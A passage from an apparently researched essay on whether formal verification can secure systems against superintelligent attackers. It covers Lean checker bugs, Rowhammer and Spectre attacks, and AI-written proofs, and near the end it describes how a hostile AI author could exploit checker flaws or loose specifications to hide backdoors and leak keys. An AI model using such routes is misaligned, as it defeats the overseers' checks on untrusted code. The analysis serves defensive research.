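The servers encrypt each answer with a one-time pad. They share a random key $k$ that is as long as the message $m$, use it only once, and combine the two bit by bit to get the encrypted message $c = m \oplus k$. If the message has $\ell$ bits, there are $2^\ell$ equally likely keys, and exactly one of them turns $m$ into any given $c$. Therefore

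$$P(c \mid m) = 2^{-\ell}$$

for every message of that length. The encrypted message is equally likely whichever message the server sent, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited intelligence and computing power can't use it to tell two messages of the same length apart.

But "yes" has three letters and "no" has two. At eight bits per letter, the eavesdropper sees either 24 bits or 16 and knows the answer. The theorem is still true, because it only compares messages of the same length.

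The company can fix this by padding every answer to 128 bits. But suppose the second server refuses immediately if an approval is missing and spends two seconds on further checks before answering yes. The eavesdropper can then tell the answers apart by timing them. The proof couldn't have revealed this problem because its model doesn't include time.

A better specification would define $O(m)$ as everything the eavesdropper can observe when the server sends $m$, including the encrypted bits, how many there are and when they arrive. It would require $O(\text{yes})$ and $O(\text{no})$ to have the same probability distribution. Any attempt to prove this about the original system would fail and expose both leaks. The company could meet the requirement by sending 128 bits exactly five seconds after every request.

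The company still has to decide what goes into $O$, and a superintelligence might think of something the company left out. But the company doesn't have to foresee every *cause* of a leak. A fixed schedule hides the effect of slow checks, a busy disk and anything else that changes the response time, provided the server is always ready within five seconds.

The size of a leak also matters. If the eavesdropper can distinguish $n$ combinations of length and timing, one answer reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits. With two combinations, that is one bit, which is enough to reveal a yes or a no. An attacker who got one bit per answer about a random 256-bit key would need at least 256 answers to learn the whole key. The company can use that number to decide how often to replace the key.

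### When the checker is wrong

Lean's *kernel* is the small part of the system that checks each finished proof. If it can be made to accept a contradiction, it can be made to accept any statement, including "this program never reveals its key", because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin had found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers said an attacker could use that bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

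The other bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Ramana Kumar used it, with AI assistance, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a small example.

Lean users can protect themselves from a faulty kernel by running a second checker that other people wrote. One such checker, nanoda, didn't have the kernel's bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Someone who ran both checkers would have seen both accept a false theorem.

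In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a function that extracts part of a string, not to the kernel's logic. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in many other proof systems, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

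A theorem can also mislead readers even when the kernel works perfectly. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication, then proved a theorem that Lean displayed as $1 + 0 = 0$. The theorem passed the standard checks. A dishonest author could similarly redefine a word like "authorised" in a specification hundreds of pages long.

These false theorems were deliberate tricks, and none of them undermines an honest proof. The Collatz bug would have misled an honest team only if they had accidentally used a strange construction that hid a real mistake in their program. But a hostile AI writing the proof can first look for a bug in the checker and then write a program with a flaw that the bug will hide, so the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues describe gives much less protection against it. Ruthenis's warning about poisoned proofs was therefore correct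 for Lean in July 2026, and the attack didn't require a superintelligence.

### Proofs about the physical world

The failures described so far concern computers, where people can at least write down exactly what they want to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope for proofs about physical machines, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make dangerous pathogens. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives five reasons to think that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term.

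- Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and any model of the physical world is only an approximation.
- The most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, he thinks, one would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of the science.
- Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Google researchers needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain.
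- AI will help with proving theorems, but there is little evidence that it will soon help much with modelling. By the time it does, it may already be superintelligent, which is too late.
- A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. Someone would have to keep inspecting it for defects and hidden changes.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's own software wouldn't make it fail, but they didn't prove that it would land safely. Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about 50% and attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

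Improving the software on a Mars mission leaves the other risks roughly the same, but an attacker who can't get in through the software will try something else. Perfect software might therefore achieve almost nothing, or it might stop the attack completely if the attacker is far away and can reach the system only over a network.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are difficult, but he expected both the need for them and AI's mathematical ability to grow quickly. He also argued that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, as CSER did about the halting problem. As for the physical world, he pointed out that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday events and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models.

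CompCert, like seL4, supports the point about design, but the point about physics is much weaker. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide a usable model of a human body, and another participant in the discussion doubted that an expert could work out from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure.

One of Dickson's critics objected that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed a machine that can't make *certain* pathogens, which is a narrower task than simulating a body. That task is more realistic. If the machine's software refuses every DNA sequence on a list, people can prove that it does, because the claim is only about strings of letters. They would still need to know that nobody can bypass the software, which is a claim about a physical machine. And the proof wouldn't show that the machine is harmless, because a dangerous sequence might not be on the list.

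*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects to such plans more generally, because a proof moves the problem to whether the model of the world is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. This seems largely right for a DNA synthesiser but is less convincing for a kernel, because verification exposed many bugs in seL4.

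Later in the exchange, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, so that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break specified safety rules. This is more modest than proving that an AI will never hurt anyone, and Dickson's objections about bodies and brains mostly don't apply to it. As another participant pointed out, proving that a program withstands attack requires a description of that program, but not the description of everything else that would be needed to prove it never damages anything else. Ruthenis's claim about computers mainly concerns resistance to attack, which is the easier problem. But he also applies the claim to cells, minds and governments, where Dickson's objections are a serious obstacle to any defence based on proof.

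### How much does a small trusted base help?

Defenders of formal verification can reply that all the documented software failures were in the trusted computing base. If that base is small, people can review and test it far more thoroughly than a whole system, and then verify parts of it. CompCert's developer verified parts of the compiler's front end after Csmith found bugs there.

Fonseca and colleagues support this reply. The specifications, glue code and auxiliary tools where they found bugs usually came to only a few hundred lines. Their tests for these parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its glue code.

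However, they looked for bugs in only part of the trusted base. They left out the operating system, the core of the verifiers and the hardware, and they acknowledge that their results may underrepresent bugs in other parts. A proof checker has a small trusted base, and perhaps a system built on seL4 does too, but a verified program running on an ordinary server also depends on an operating system with millions of lines of code. A superintelligence attacking such a server could ignore the verified program and look for a flaw in the operating system.

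A small base also attracts attention. The flaw in Lean's runtime affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, so an attacker who found it first could have tried it on many programs at once. Defenders also benefit from a shared base, since one repair protects everyone who installs it.

Proof checkers are probably the easiest part to make trustworthy. Lean's developers list several independent versions of the kernel and run a public site where anyone can submit another, because a disagreement between two versions exposes a bug in one of them. If each version has a probability $p$ of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, then all $k$ versions have one with probability $p^k$. With three versions, this is 0.1% if $p$ is 10%, but 73% if $p$ is 90%. Extra checkers are therefore valuable only once each is already good. The events of July 2026 suggest that $p$ was still high,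 although every repair lowers it. The flaws may also be correlated, because people who implement the same complicated logic can misunderstand it in the same way.

A simpler logic would make each checker easier to get right. Eventually, a checker of a few hundred lines that many people have read and several teams have rewritten might contain no flaws, in which case even a superintelligence couldn't find one.

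The specification is harder to secure because no checker can compare it with what people want. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately damaging a program and verifying it again. If it still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the damage removed. Their tool randomly changed three of IronFleet's functions until it disabled the protection against repeated requests and verification still passed. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

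A defender can run this test without being cleverer than the attacker, and a bank that ran it would have discovered the problem of repeated payments. The test can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the program and the specification, such as one about the response time of the server that answered "yes" or "no". A superintelligence would do best to look for such omissions.

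## Attacks through the hardware

A proof about software holds only on a machine that matches the proof's model. In the model for the earlier program that stored ten numbers, a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it, but cells in real memory chips can change at other times. In the model, a user also learns only what the program returns, but real processors can reveal more.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, has not been tampered with, and stays within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory, the kernel may no longer behave as proved.

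### Rowhammer

The main memory of most computers, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row of cells at least every 64 milliseconds. Manufacturers pack the rows so tightly that opening one row drains a little charge from its neighbours. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program opens the same rows tens of thousands of times between refreshes, which can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so no permission check stops it.

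The first published study of Rowhammer, in 2014, found the effect in 110 of 129 memory modules (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, 2025). A year later, Seaborn and Dullien (the same Dullien who formalised weird machines) used it to gain kernel privileges (*Thunderhammer*, 2025).

seL4 keeps its records of who may use which memory in the same chips as everything else. A flip in the right place could therefore give one compartment access to another's data, even though every line of the kernel did what its proof says.

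But proofs can account for the effect. In *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, Berger and Naseredini (2026) define a small programming language in which any read or write may flip bits elsewhere, with whatever probabilities one chooses. They place the important variables so far apart that using one can't disturb another. They prove in Lean that those variables always have the same values as on a computer without Rowhammer, and that flips can't introduce new leaks.

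Someone still has to know how far apart the memory rows must be, which depends on the chips rather than the programs. The Half-Double attack, published in 2022, flips bits by hammering mainly a row two places away, while the usual defence protected only immediate neighbours.

### Spectre and Meltdown

When a modern processor reaches a check such as $i < n$, it can predict the outcome and carry on without waiting for slow steps to finish. Engineers call this *speculative execution*. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can learn what is in the cache by timing its own reads.

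In the list program, a user who asks for position −1 gets "refused". A speculating processor might still read the secret key in cell 99 before it finishes the check. The program never returns the key, so it meets its specification. But if nearby code uses the key to choose which other memory to fetch, the fetch leaves a trace in the cache, and an attacker can infer the key from it. Spectre works this way. Meltdown is more direct, because a program on the affected processors could speculatively read the kernel's own memory.

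*Crisis*, which the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems wrote soon after researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre in January 2018, describes the two flaws as affecting almost every x86 processor of the previous two decades. Spectre also affected several Arm processors. seL4 was vulnerable to Meltdown, and programs running on it could use Spectre to attack the kernel and each other.

The group responded to Meltdown with a patch similar to the one Linux adopted. They expected it to slow seL4 more than larger kernels, because a microkernel switches between programs' memory more often and the patch added further switches. One form of Spectre trains the processor's predictor, so seL4 can clear the predictor when it switches programs. This was so slow on x86 that the group made it optional, and in *Protect cross-userspace Spectre attacks (both variant 1 and 2)*, a GitHub discussion, a developer explains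 that it is off by default. The kernel can't stop the form of Spectre in the example above from working between programs, so each program's developers have to add barriers to their own code.

Neither flaw made a seL4 theorem false, since the confidentiality proof leaves out timing. But a company that had read that confidentiality was proved, and had put its approval page and signing program on one Arm processor, could still have lost its key. When a user asked about such flaws two years later, Gernot Heiser (2020), one of the group's researchers, replied that verification "has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware".

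### The case that these attacks hardly matter

A LessWrong commenter called anonymousaisafety, who also sketched the cluster of monitoring computers described earlier, thinks that dozens of published hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to pad researchers' bibliographies. One of the people who dispute Ruthenis's claim credits this commenter with changing their mind about such attacks. On this account Rowhammer works only under demanding conditions:

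- The attacker knows the exact hardware and software, and which bit to flip.
- The target runs the attacker's code without interruption for minutes to days.
- If the memory corrects errors, the attacker knows the exact method it uses.
- The target doesn't *scrub* its memory, meaning read through it and repair errors, faster than flips build up.
- No other machines check the target's results. Three separate computers that vote would overrule one with flipped bits.
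- The target doesn't crash, which is what usually happens when someone flips bits semi-randomly.

The commenter concludes that people can already build effectively unhackable systems. Such a system has a program that nobody can modify, never runs outside code, accepts very few kinds of input, and has redundant hardware.

Servers are a good test of the reply because they use *error-correcting memory*, which stores check bits alongside the data. *ECCploit* (VUSec, 2018) reported bit flips that got past this protection on an older generation of machines. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported flips that got past it on Intel servers with DDR4 memory and default settings.

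These servers store 64 check bits with every 512 bits of data. Only some combinations are valid, and any two valid ones differ in at least four bits. Four flips in the right places would therefore go undetected, but memory chips rarely have four weak cells in such places. The attackers needed only two flips, because the server is also designed to correct the failure of a whole chip. Suppose two valid combinations differ in two bits on chip A, one on chip B and one on chip C. If the attacker flips the bits on B and C, the server treats the error as a failure of chip A and flips the other two bits, which produces the other valid combination. Most of the modules the attackers tested had thousands of suitable places per gigabyte.

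Kamadan and colleagues used this to alter a public key in a server's memory, and the server then accepted messages that the key's owner had never signed. A customer's computer attacked this way would install an update that the software company never approved.

The researchers did need exact knowledge, as the reply says, but much of it applies to many machines. They worked out the error-correction method once, with an instrument attached to their own server, and it was the same for two generations of Intel processors. The weak cells differ from module to module, so an attacker has to search for them on each target. The researchers did this from software by timing reads, which took three to four times longer when the server had to correct an error. The commenter is right that an attack doesn't transfer unchanged, but an attacker can do the remaining work from inside the target.

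On an idle server, the first useful flip took about 2.5 hours on average, and none of the ten runs caused a crash. When the server was running another demanding program, it took about 10 hours, and five of ten runs crashed the machine. The server logged the errors it corrected, so an administrator who read the logs could have noticed the attack.

The commenter claims frequent scrubbing is feasible only for systems with very little memory, and the arithmetic supports this. Two weak cells in the same row can flip within a single 64-millisecond refresh period. A server with 256 gigabytes of memory that reads 100 gigabytes a second takes about 2.6 seconds to read everything once, which is too slow. A small controller with one megabyte that reads a gigabyte a second takes a thousandth of a second, and each read also recharges the row.

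### Newer memory

DDR5 memory is harder to attack than DDR4. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that DDR5's built-in defences have considerably fewer blind spots, so an attacker has to keep track of thousands of refresh operations. The team's attack still succeeded, and Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as the first Rowhammer exploit to gain elevated privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5. The fastest attack took 109 seconds (Particle News, *Phoenix Rowhammer attack defeats DDR5 protections enabling rapid privilege escalation*). However, the team tested only 15 modules from one manufacturer on one AMD platform (Tom's Hardware, *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*).

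Attackers can also get in through graphics cards. Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026) describes three attacks that flip bits in an Nvidia card's memory and then take over the whole computer. Two of them work only if the computer's IOMMU, the unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, is off, which is the default on most computers. seL4's proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory.

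The third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. It corrupts data that the card is allowed to access, then exploits memory-safety bugs in Nvidia's driver to get further. The attack needs both the flipped bits and the driver bugs, which is the kind of combination Ruthenis warns about. A driver proven memory-safe for any data the card supplied would have stopped it.

The target also doesn't always have to run the attacker's code. *Thunderhammer* describes flipping bits from a device plugged into the computer, including through a USB-C port. The commenter would presumably reply that someone with physical access has already won.

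### Today's attackers and a better one

The reply still describes today's attackers well. Heckel and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks and knew of no case of anyone using one outside academia. They also found that many of the papers tested few modules, overestimated what attackers can do, or assumed unrealistic situations. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because ordinary memory doesn't record bit flips. But criminals have little reason to use Rowhammer while they can trick somebody into opening a file.

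That reason weakens as software improves. If a company replaces its vulnerable programs with verified ones, the hardware may become the easiest way in, even if it is no easier to attack than before. The absence of real attacks shows that Rowhammer is less attractive than other available attacks, but it is weak evidence of how a verified system would fare.

A superintelligence would also find several of the conditions much easier to meet. It could study the same model of server in advance, work out the error-correction method and learn to avoid crashes. Google writes that current defences use too little randomness, so anyone who understands how they work can design a pattern of reads that gets past them. Human researchers keep finding such patterns. *ρHammer* (2025) observes that Rowhammer attacks had not become more potent, contrary to expectations, then presents a method that revived them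 on recent Intel processors.

Other conditions depend on access, which intelligence doesn't directly provide. The Nethammer attack flips bits by sending a computer large amounts of network traffic, so the target doesn't have to run the attacker's code. The commenter proposes limiting the rate of traffic. In the most sensitive memory modules that Kamadan and colleagues tested, the first flip took about 18,000 openings of a row. If the network lets through 1,000 messages a second, 64 arrive in one refresh period, so each would have to make the computer open the same row about 280 times to flip a bit. The defender can check whether any permitted message does that, and the result doesn't depend on who sends it.

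The reply therefore supports only the narrow claim that a machine may be safe from Rowhammer attacks by a superintelligent attacker if it runs one fixed program and accepts simple messages at a low rate. A signing server could be built this way. The argument is much weaker for a cloud server that runs strangers' programs. The commenter agrees, writing that anyone who lets outsiders run code on a machine should expect a side-channel attack sooner or later.

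### Countermeasures and what they cost

The simplest remedy for Spectre is a processor that waits for each check to finish before it continues. Such processors exist, mostly in small devices, but they are much slower. The slowdown hardly matters for the signing server, which signs a few updates a day, but it would matter far more to a company that trains AI models or runs a busy website.

A verified processor design comes with a proof that its circuits carry out each instruction as the manual describes. The proof rules out many mistakes but wouldn't have ruled out Spectre, because the manual doesn't cover timing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the interface between hardware and software has always left out how fast the hardware works. Designers would have to agree on what a processor must guarantee about timing before anyone could prove that a design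 meets that guarantee.

Heiser, Qian Ge and others have proposed such an agreement as part of *time protection*, which aims to stop one program from affecting how long another takes. For every part of the processor that stores traces of earlier activity, the kernel must either give each program its own share or reset that part before the next program runs. The kernel can divide the large caches, but it has to reset the small caches and the predictors. A reset may take longer after some programs than after others, so the kernel always waits for the longest time a reset could take, much as the server that answered "yes" or "no" replied on a fixed schedule.

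*Time Protection* (2018) reported that a version of this in seL4 removed timing channels with little overhead, as far as existing hardware allowed. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge evaluated had no instruction for resetting many of their internal parts, so some channels stayed open. Dividing a cache also wastes memory, because the shares have to be equal.

An open RISC-V processor now has an instruction that resets everything within a core and waits until a set time, and a large cache that can be divided more flexibly. In 2026 Sison and his colleagues were still working on a proof that seL4 provides time protection on hardware with these features. The proof assumes the hardware provides them, so someone would also have to show that the chip does.

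Time protection is a defence that doesn't depend on foreseeing each attack. In September 2017, months before the public heard of Spectre, Ge and Heiser published a warning that processors leak information through parts that programs share. Trustworthy Systems writes that dividing the predictor on Intel processors would have prevented one form of Spectre. That wouldn't have prevented Meltdown, though.

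Most remedies for Rowhammer reduce performance. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the Phoenix attack on the researchers' test systems, but Particle News reports that it slows performance by about 8.4%. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that error correction on Nvidia's workstation cards reduces performance by about 10% and only slows the attacks. Amir (2026) reports in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a newer attack, GPUThor, casts further doubt on error correction. AMD has slowed DDR5 memory as a precaution, and Antipov (2026) writes in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that ordinary users have felt the effects although nobody has reported a real attack.

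A better remedy counts how often the computer opens each row and intervenes before any count gets dangerously high. Google helped write a standard for this, called PRAC, but current DDR5 systems don't support it. Manufacturers can't add it to memory they have already sold, and the Phoenix researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that existing chips will stay vulnerable for many years. Counting can also leak information, because one program may notice the delay when another program's reads trigger an intervention. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) cites two papers on timing channels that Rowhammer defences create.

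Voting among three machines requires at least three times as much hardware, and how well it works depends on what the machines compare. Suppose an attacker alters the public key that one of the three machines uses to check updates. If the machines compare only their answers, nobody notices until the next genuine update arrives and one machine rejects it, which leaves the attacker time to work on a second machine. If they compare the contents of their memory every second, the attacker has to alter two machines in the same way within a second. Voting does nothing against Spectre, because a machine that leaks a secret key still gives correct answers.

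Physical isolation protects against both kinds of attack. If the signing program has a processor and memory to itself, no other program can hammer its memory rows or time its cache. The company gives up the savings from sharing hardware, and it still has to consider signals that leave the machine, such as the sound of a hard disk.

### Physics outside the model

Engineers can prove that a row-counting defence works if they know how many openings a row can withstand. They get that number by measuring chips, and it varies. Among the server modules that Kamadan and colleagues tested, the average number of openings before the first bit flip ranged from about 18,000 to 66,000. In a related effect called RowPress, keeping a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours after far fewer openings. A defence that only counted openings could be provably correct and still miss this effect.

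*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) aims to bridge the gap between experimental results on effects such as Rowhammer and the predictions of physical models of the chips. DRAM is among the most common electronic components in the world, and specialists have studied Rowhammer for over a decade. If they are still reconciling their models with their measurements, a superintelligence could plausibly discover other effects that nobody has thought to measure. Wide safety margins help defenders against unexpectedly strong versions of a known effect but may not help against a new one.

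### Chips the defender can't inspect

A buyer has almost no way to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, and the buyer usually sees neither the design nor the factory.

Testing can't show that a chip is unaltered. An attacker could add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular 128-bit number, then unlocks the machine. A tester who tried a billion random numbers a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of finding that number. Examining the circuits under a microscope could reveal the change but usually destroys the chip. A company that buys a large batch can examine a sample. If one chip in ten has been altered, examining 44 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. But if the attacker altered only the chip meant for the signing server, the company will probably miss it.

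Chips made before a superintelligence existed offer some protection, because it can't have altered them at the factory. People may have altered them, though, and old memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer. Many chips also accept new firmware after they leave the factory, and the Caliptra flaw shows that the check on that firmware can fail.

The company can also limit what an altered chip can do. Some signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, and a malicious chip could choose those numbers so that the signatures gradually reveal the key. The chip has almost no way left to leak the key if the company uses a scheme in which each update has exactly one valid signature, checks every signature on a second machine from another manufacturer, and releases the signatures on a fixed schedule. The chip could still fail to sign, but the company would notice.

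## Whether AI can write proofs for complex systems

Even on perfect hardware, a proof protects only the software that somebody has had time to verify, and verification has been very slow. The seL4 team took 2.2 person-years to design and write their kernel, and the proof took about 20, as *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) notes. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), which gives the effort such proofs take as a reason people verify so little software.

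At seL4's rate, a proof for the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the code. Programmers would rewrite much of Linux before anyone finished the proof. If "impossible" means "far too much work", this estimate is the best evidence for Ruthenis's claim.

AI could change this because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs. It doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

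Suppose a model gets a proof step right in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, it needs 100 of them on average, and the failures use up only computing time. The same model would be nearly useless for writing ordinary code, because nobody could easily tell which attempt to keep. More attempts don't help, though, if the model lacks an idea the proof needs or the statement is false, and the user may not know which is the problem.

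Kleppmann also considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. Lean's Collatz bug showed seven months later that this is too optimistic when the proof's author is hostile.

Mathematicians already rely on proofs that only a computer can check. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code. The organisation that develops Lean checked the proof by computer and reported "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

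### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, published the largest test so far of whether AI can write proofs for ordinary software. They had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Libraries are collections of code that many programs share, for example to decompress files or decode images.

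Developers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries. Each test has an *entry point*, a short piece of code that passes generated strings of bytes to the library, and a crash reveals a bug. Claude turned these tests into specifications by requiring the same good behaviour for *every* string up to a certain size. For an entry point $E$, the specification is roughly

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } E(x) \text{ exits normally.}$$

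According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a program must finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion to exit normally. An assertion is a check that programmers put in their own code, such as "this list is never empty here". Fuzzing cannot establish that a program exits normally on every input, because there are far too many inputs to try.

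Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq, the proof system that CompCert's developers used, checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, which is more than the whole seL4 project had accumulated by 2022.

A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug that violates the specification, and Claude found many bugs along the way. RBC-Ukraine describes several:

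- In a decompressor, a counter could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its memory.
- An image decoder had a flaw that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.
- One program could read outside its memory if operations on files happened in a particular order.
- libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get around a restriction on loading files.

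The outlet reports hundreds of hidden bugs, but it is retelling another outlet's account, so the total is less certain than the examples. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. A proof can catch flaws like the one in the image decoder, which fuzzers can miss because they usually try much smaller inputs to save time.

Unlike seL4, most open-source libraries weren't designed to be verified. The October work is therefore evidence that software not built for verification can still be verified, at least for simple properties.

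The properties are very simple, though. An image decoder that turned every picture black would meet its specification, and so would a signature checker that accepted every forgery. The proofs start from about two entry points per library, so they also leave out any code those entry points never use. Code they do cover may still behave differently in a real application, which may call the library in ways the fuzz test doesn't.

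The proofs also cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs in a model of Linux. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, while many real programs run several threads that can change the same data. A statically linked program contains all the library code it needs, but most Linux programs load some of their library code when they start. Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, which don't run the RISC-V code that Claude verified. The security companies Zellic and V12 are trying to build a reusable method for x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the companies combine frontier models with expert human guidance and have started with a proof about one complete program.

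Defenders can deal with some of these limits themselves. For example, an attacker could send a file larger than 64 MB, but an application can refuse such files before they reach the library.

### Measured progress on verified code

In January 2024, a system called Baldur and an older tool called Thor could together prove nearly 66% of the theorems in Baldur's test, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024). People had already written the theorems, so Baldur only had to find the proofs.

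VeriBench, a set of 113 tasks, is much more demanding. A model has to turn a Python program or its description into a Lean program, along with tests, theorems about its correctness, and proofs. Compiling is only the first step, and according to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, compiled in only 12.5% of cases.

By 2026, models were much better. Researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a benchmark for writing specifications and verified programs. They judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, according to ScienceToStartup, while 81.3% passed the benchmark's own stricter scoring. The gap shows how hard it is to decide whether a specification is right, even for a short exercise.

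These tests measure different tasks, so their scores don't form a single trend. They also mostly use small programs. RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) calls it "jaw dropping" that agents proved textbook algorithms correct, but those algorithms come with clear definitions of what they should do.

Theorem has published the largest estimate of saved labour. It had AI translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove the translations correct. The company says this took about two person-days of human effort instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years. Nobody did the work by hand for comparison, and Theorem benefits from reporting a large saving. Even a tenth of that speedup would reduce the 92,000 person-years estimated for Linux to about 2,600, though the speedup may be smaller for an operating system, which is much less orderly than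 a textbook.

Experts also still have to guide the AI. When Claude Code was new, a researcher at the verification company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that the tool could finish many complex proof steps alone but needed him as a "project manager". The x86 work still involved human guidance in October 2026.

A proof also needs maintenance when the program changes, as seL4's did, and sometimes even when it doesn't. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes how Ochem proved some memory operations correct seven years earlier, but a newer version of the proof tool could no longer confirm them. He put off the repair for years because it meant several days of dull work, then gave it to an AI agent. He found the agent effective, partly because the code already contained much of the reasoning behind the proof. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells proof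 tools. If agents can do these repairs routinely, developers will be able to keep proofs up to date for software that changes every week, which matters more to most companies than a single large proof.

### Code from an author nobody trusts

A defender can verify a program without listing the ways an attacker might take it over. Suppose a web service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every answer be positive. If an attacker could send a request that let them run any code inside the service, they could make it answer zero. But a proof that the service meets its specification shows that no request can make it answer zero, so no such request exists.

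The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker could make a hijacked program do. Claude's simple proofs about the 123 libraries therefore rule out hijacking as well as crashes, without any analysis of weird machines. An attacker who could run their own code through one of the 239 entry points could crash the program, and the proofs rule out crashes. So within the model, no input under 64 MB lets an attacker take complete control.

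A weak specification rules out a complete takeover but may still allow a great deal of harm through partial control. For example, an attacker who made the adding service give wrong but positive answers wouldn't violate its specification.

Because the proof is about the program, it holds no matter who wrote the program. A company could in principle ask a hostile AI for both the program and the proof, and run the program only if a sound checker accepts the proof. A program with a hidden backdoor that broke the specification would fail this check. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to use AI that people don't trust relies on this.

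But a malicious author has more freedom than an outside attacker, because the author can choose any program that meets the specification. Suppose the adding service can also read a 256-bit secret key, and its answers are positive 32-bit numbers. The author could write a program that adds correctly until it receives a particular pair of numbers, then returns the key in pieces. Each answer can carry almost 31 bits, so nine answers would reveal the whole key. The proof would still be valid because every answer is positive.

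The same limit applies as for leaks through length and timing, so a response with $m$ permitted values can carry up to $\log_2 m$ hidden bits. If the specification permits only the correct sum, sent at a fixed time, the program's author can't hide anything in the answers. Honest programmers leave out most bad behaviour without being told to, so a specification that is good enough for them may be far too loose for a hostile programmer.

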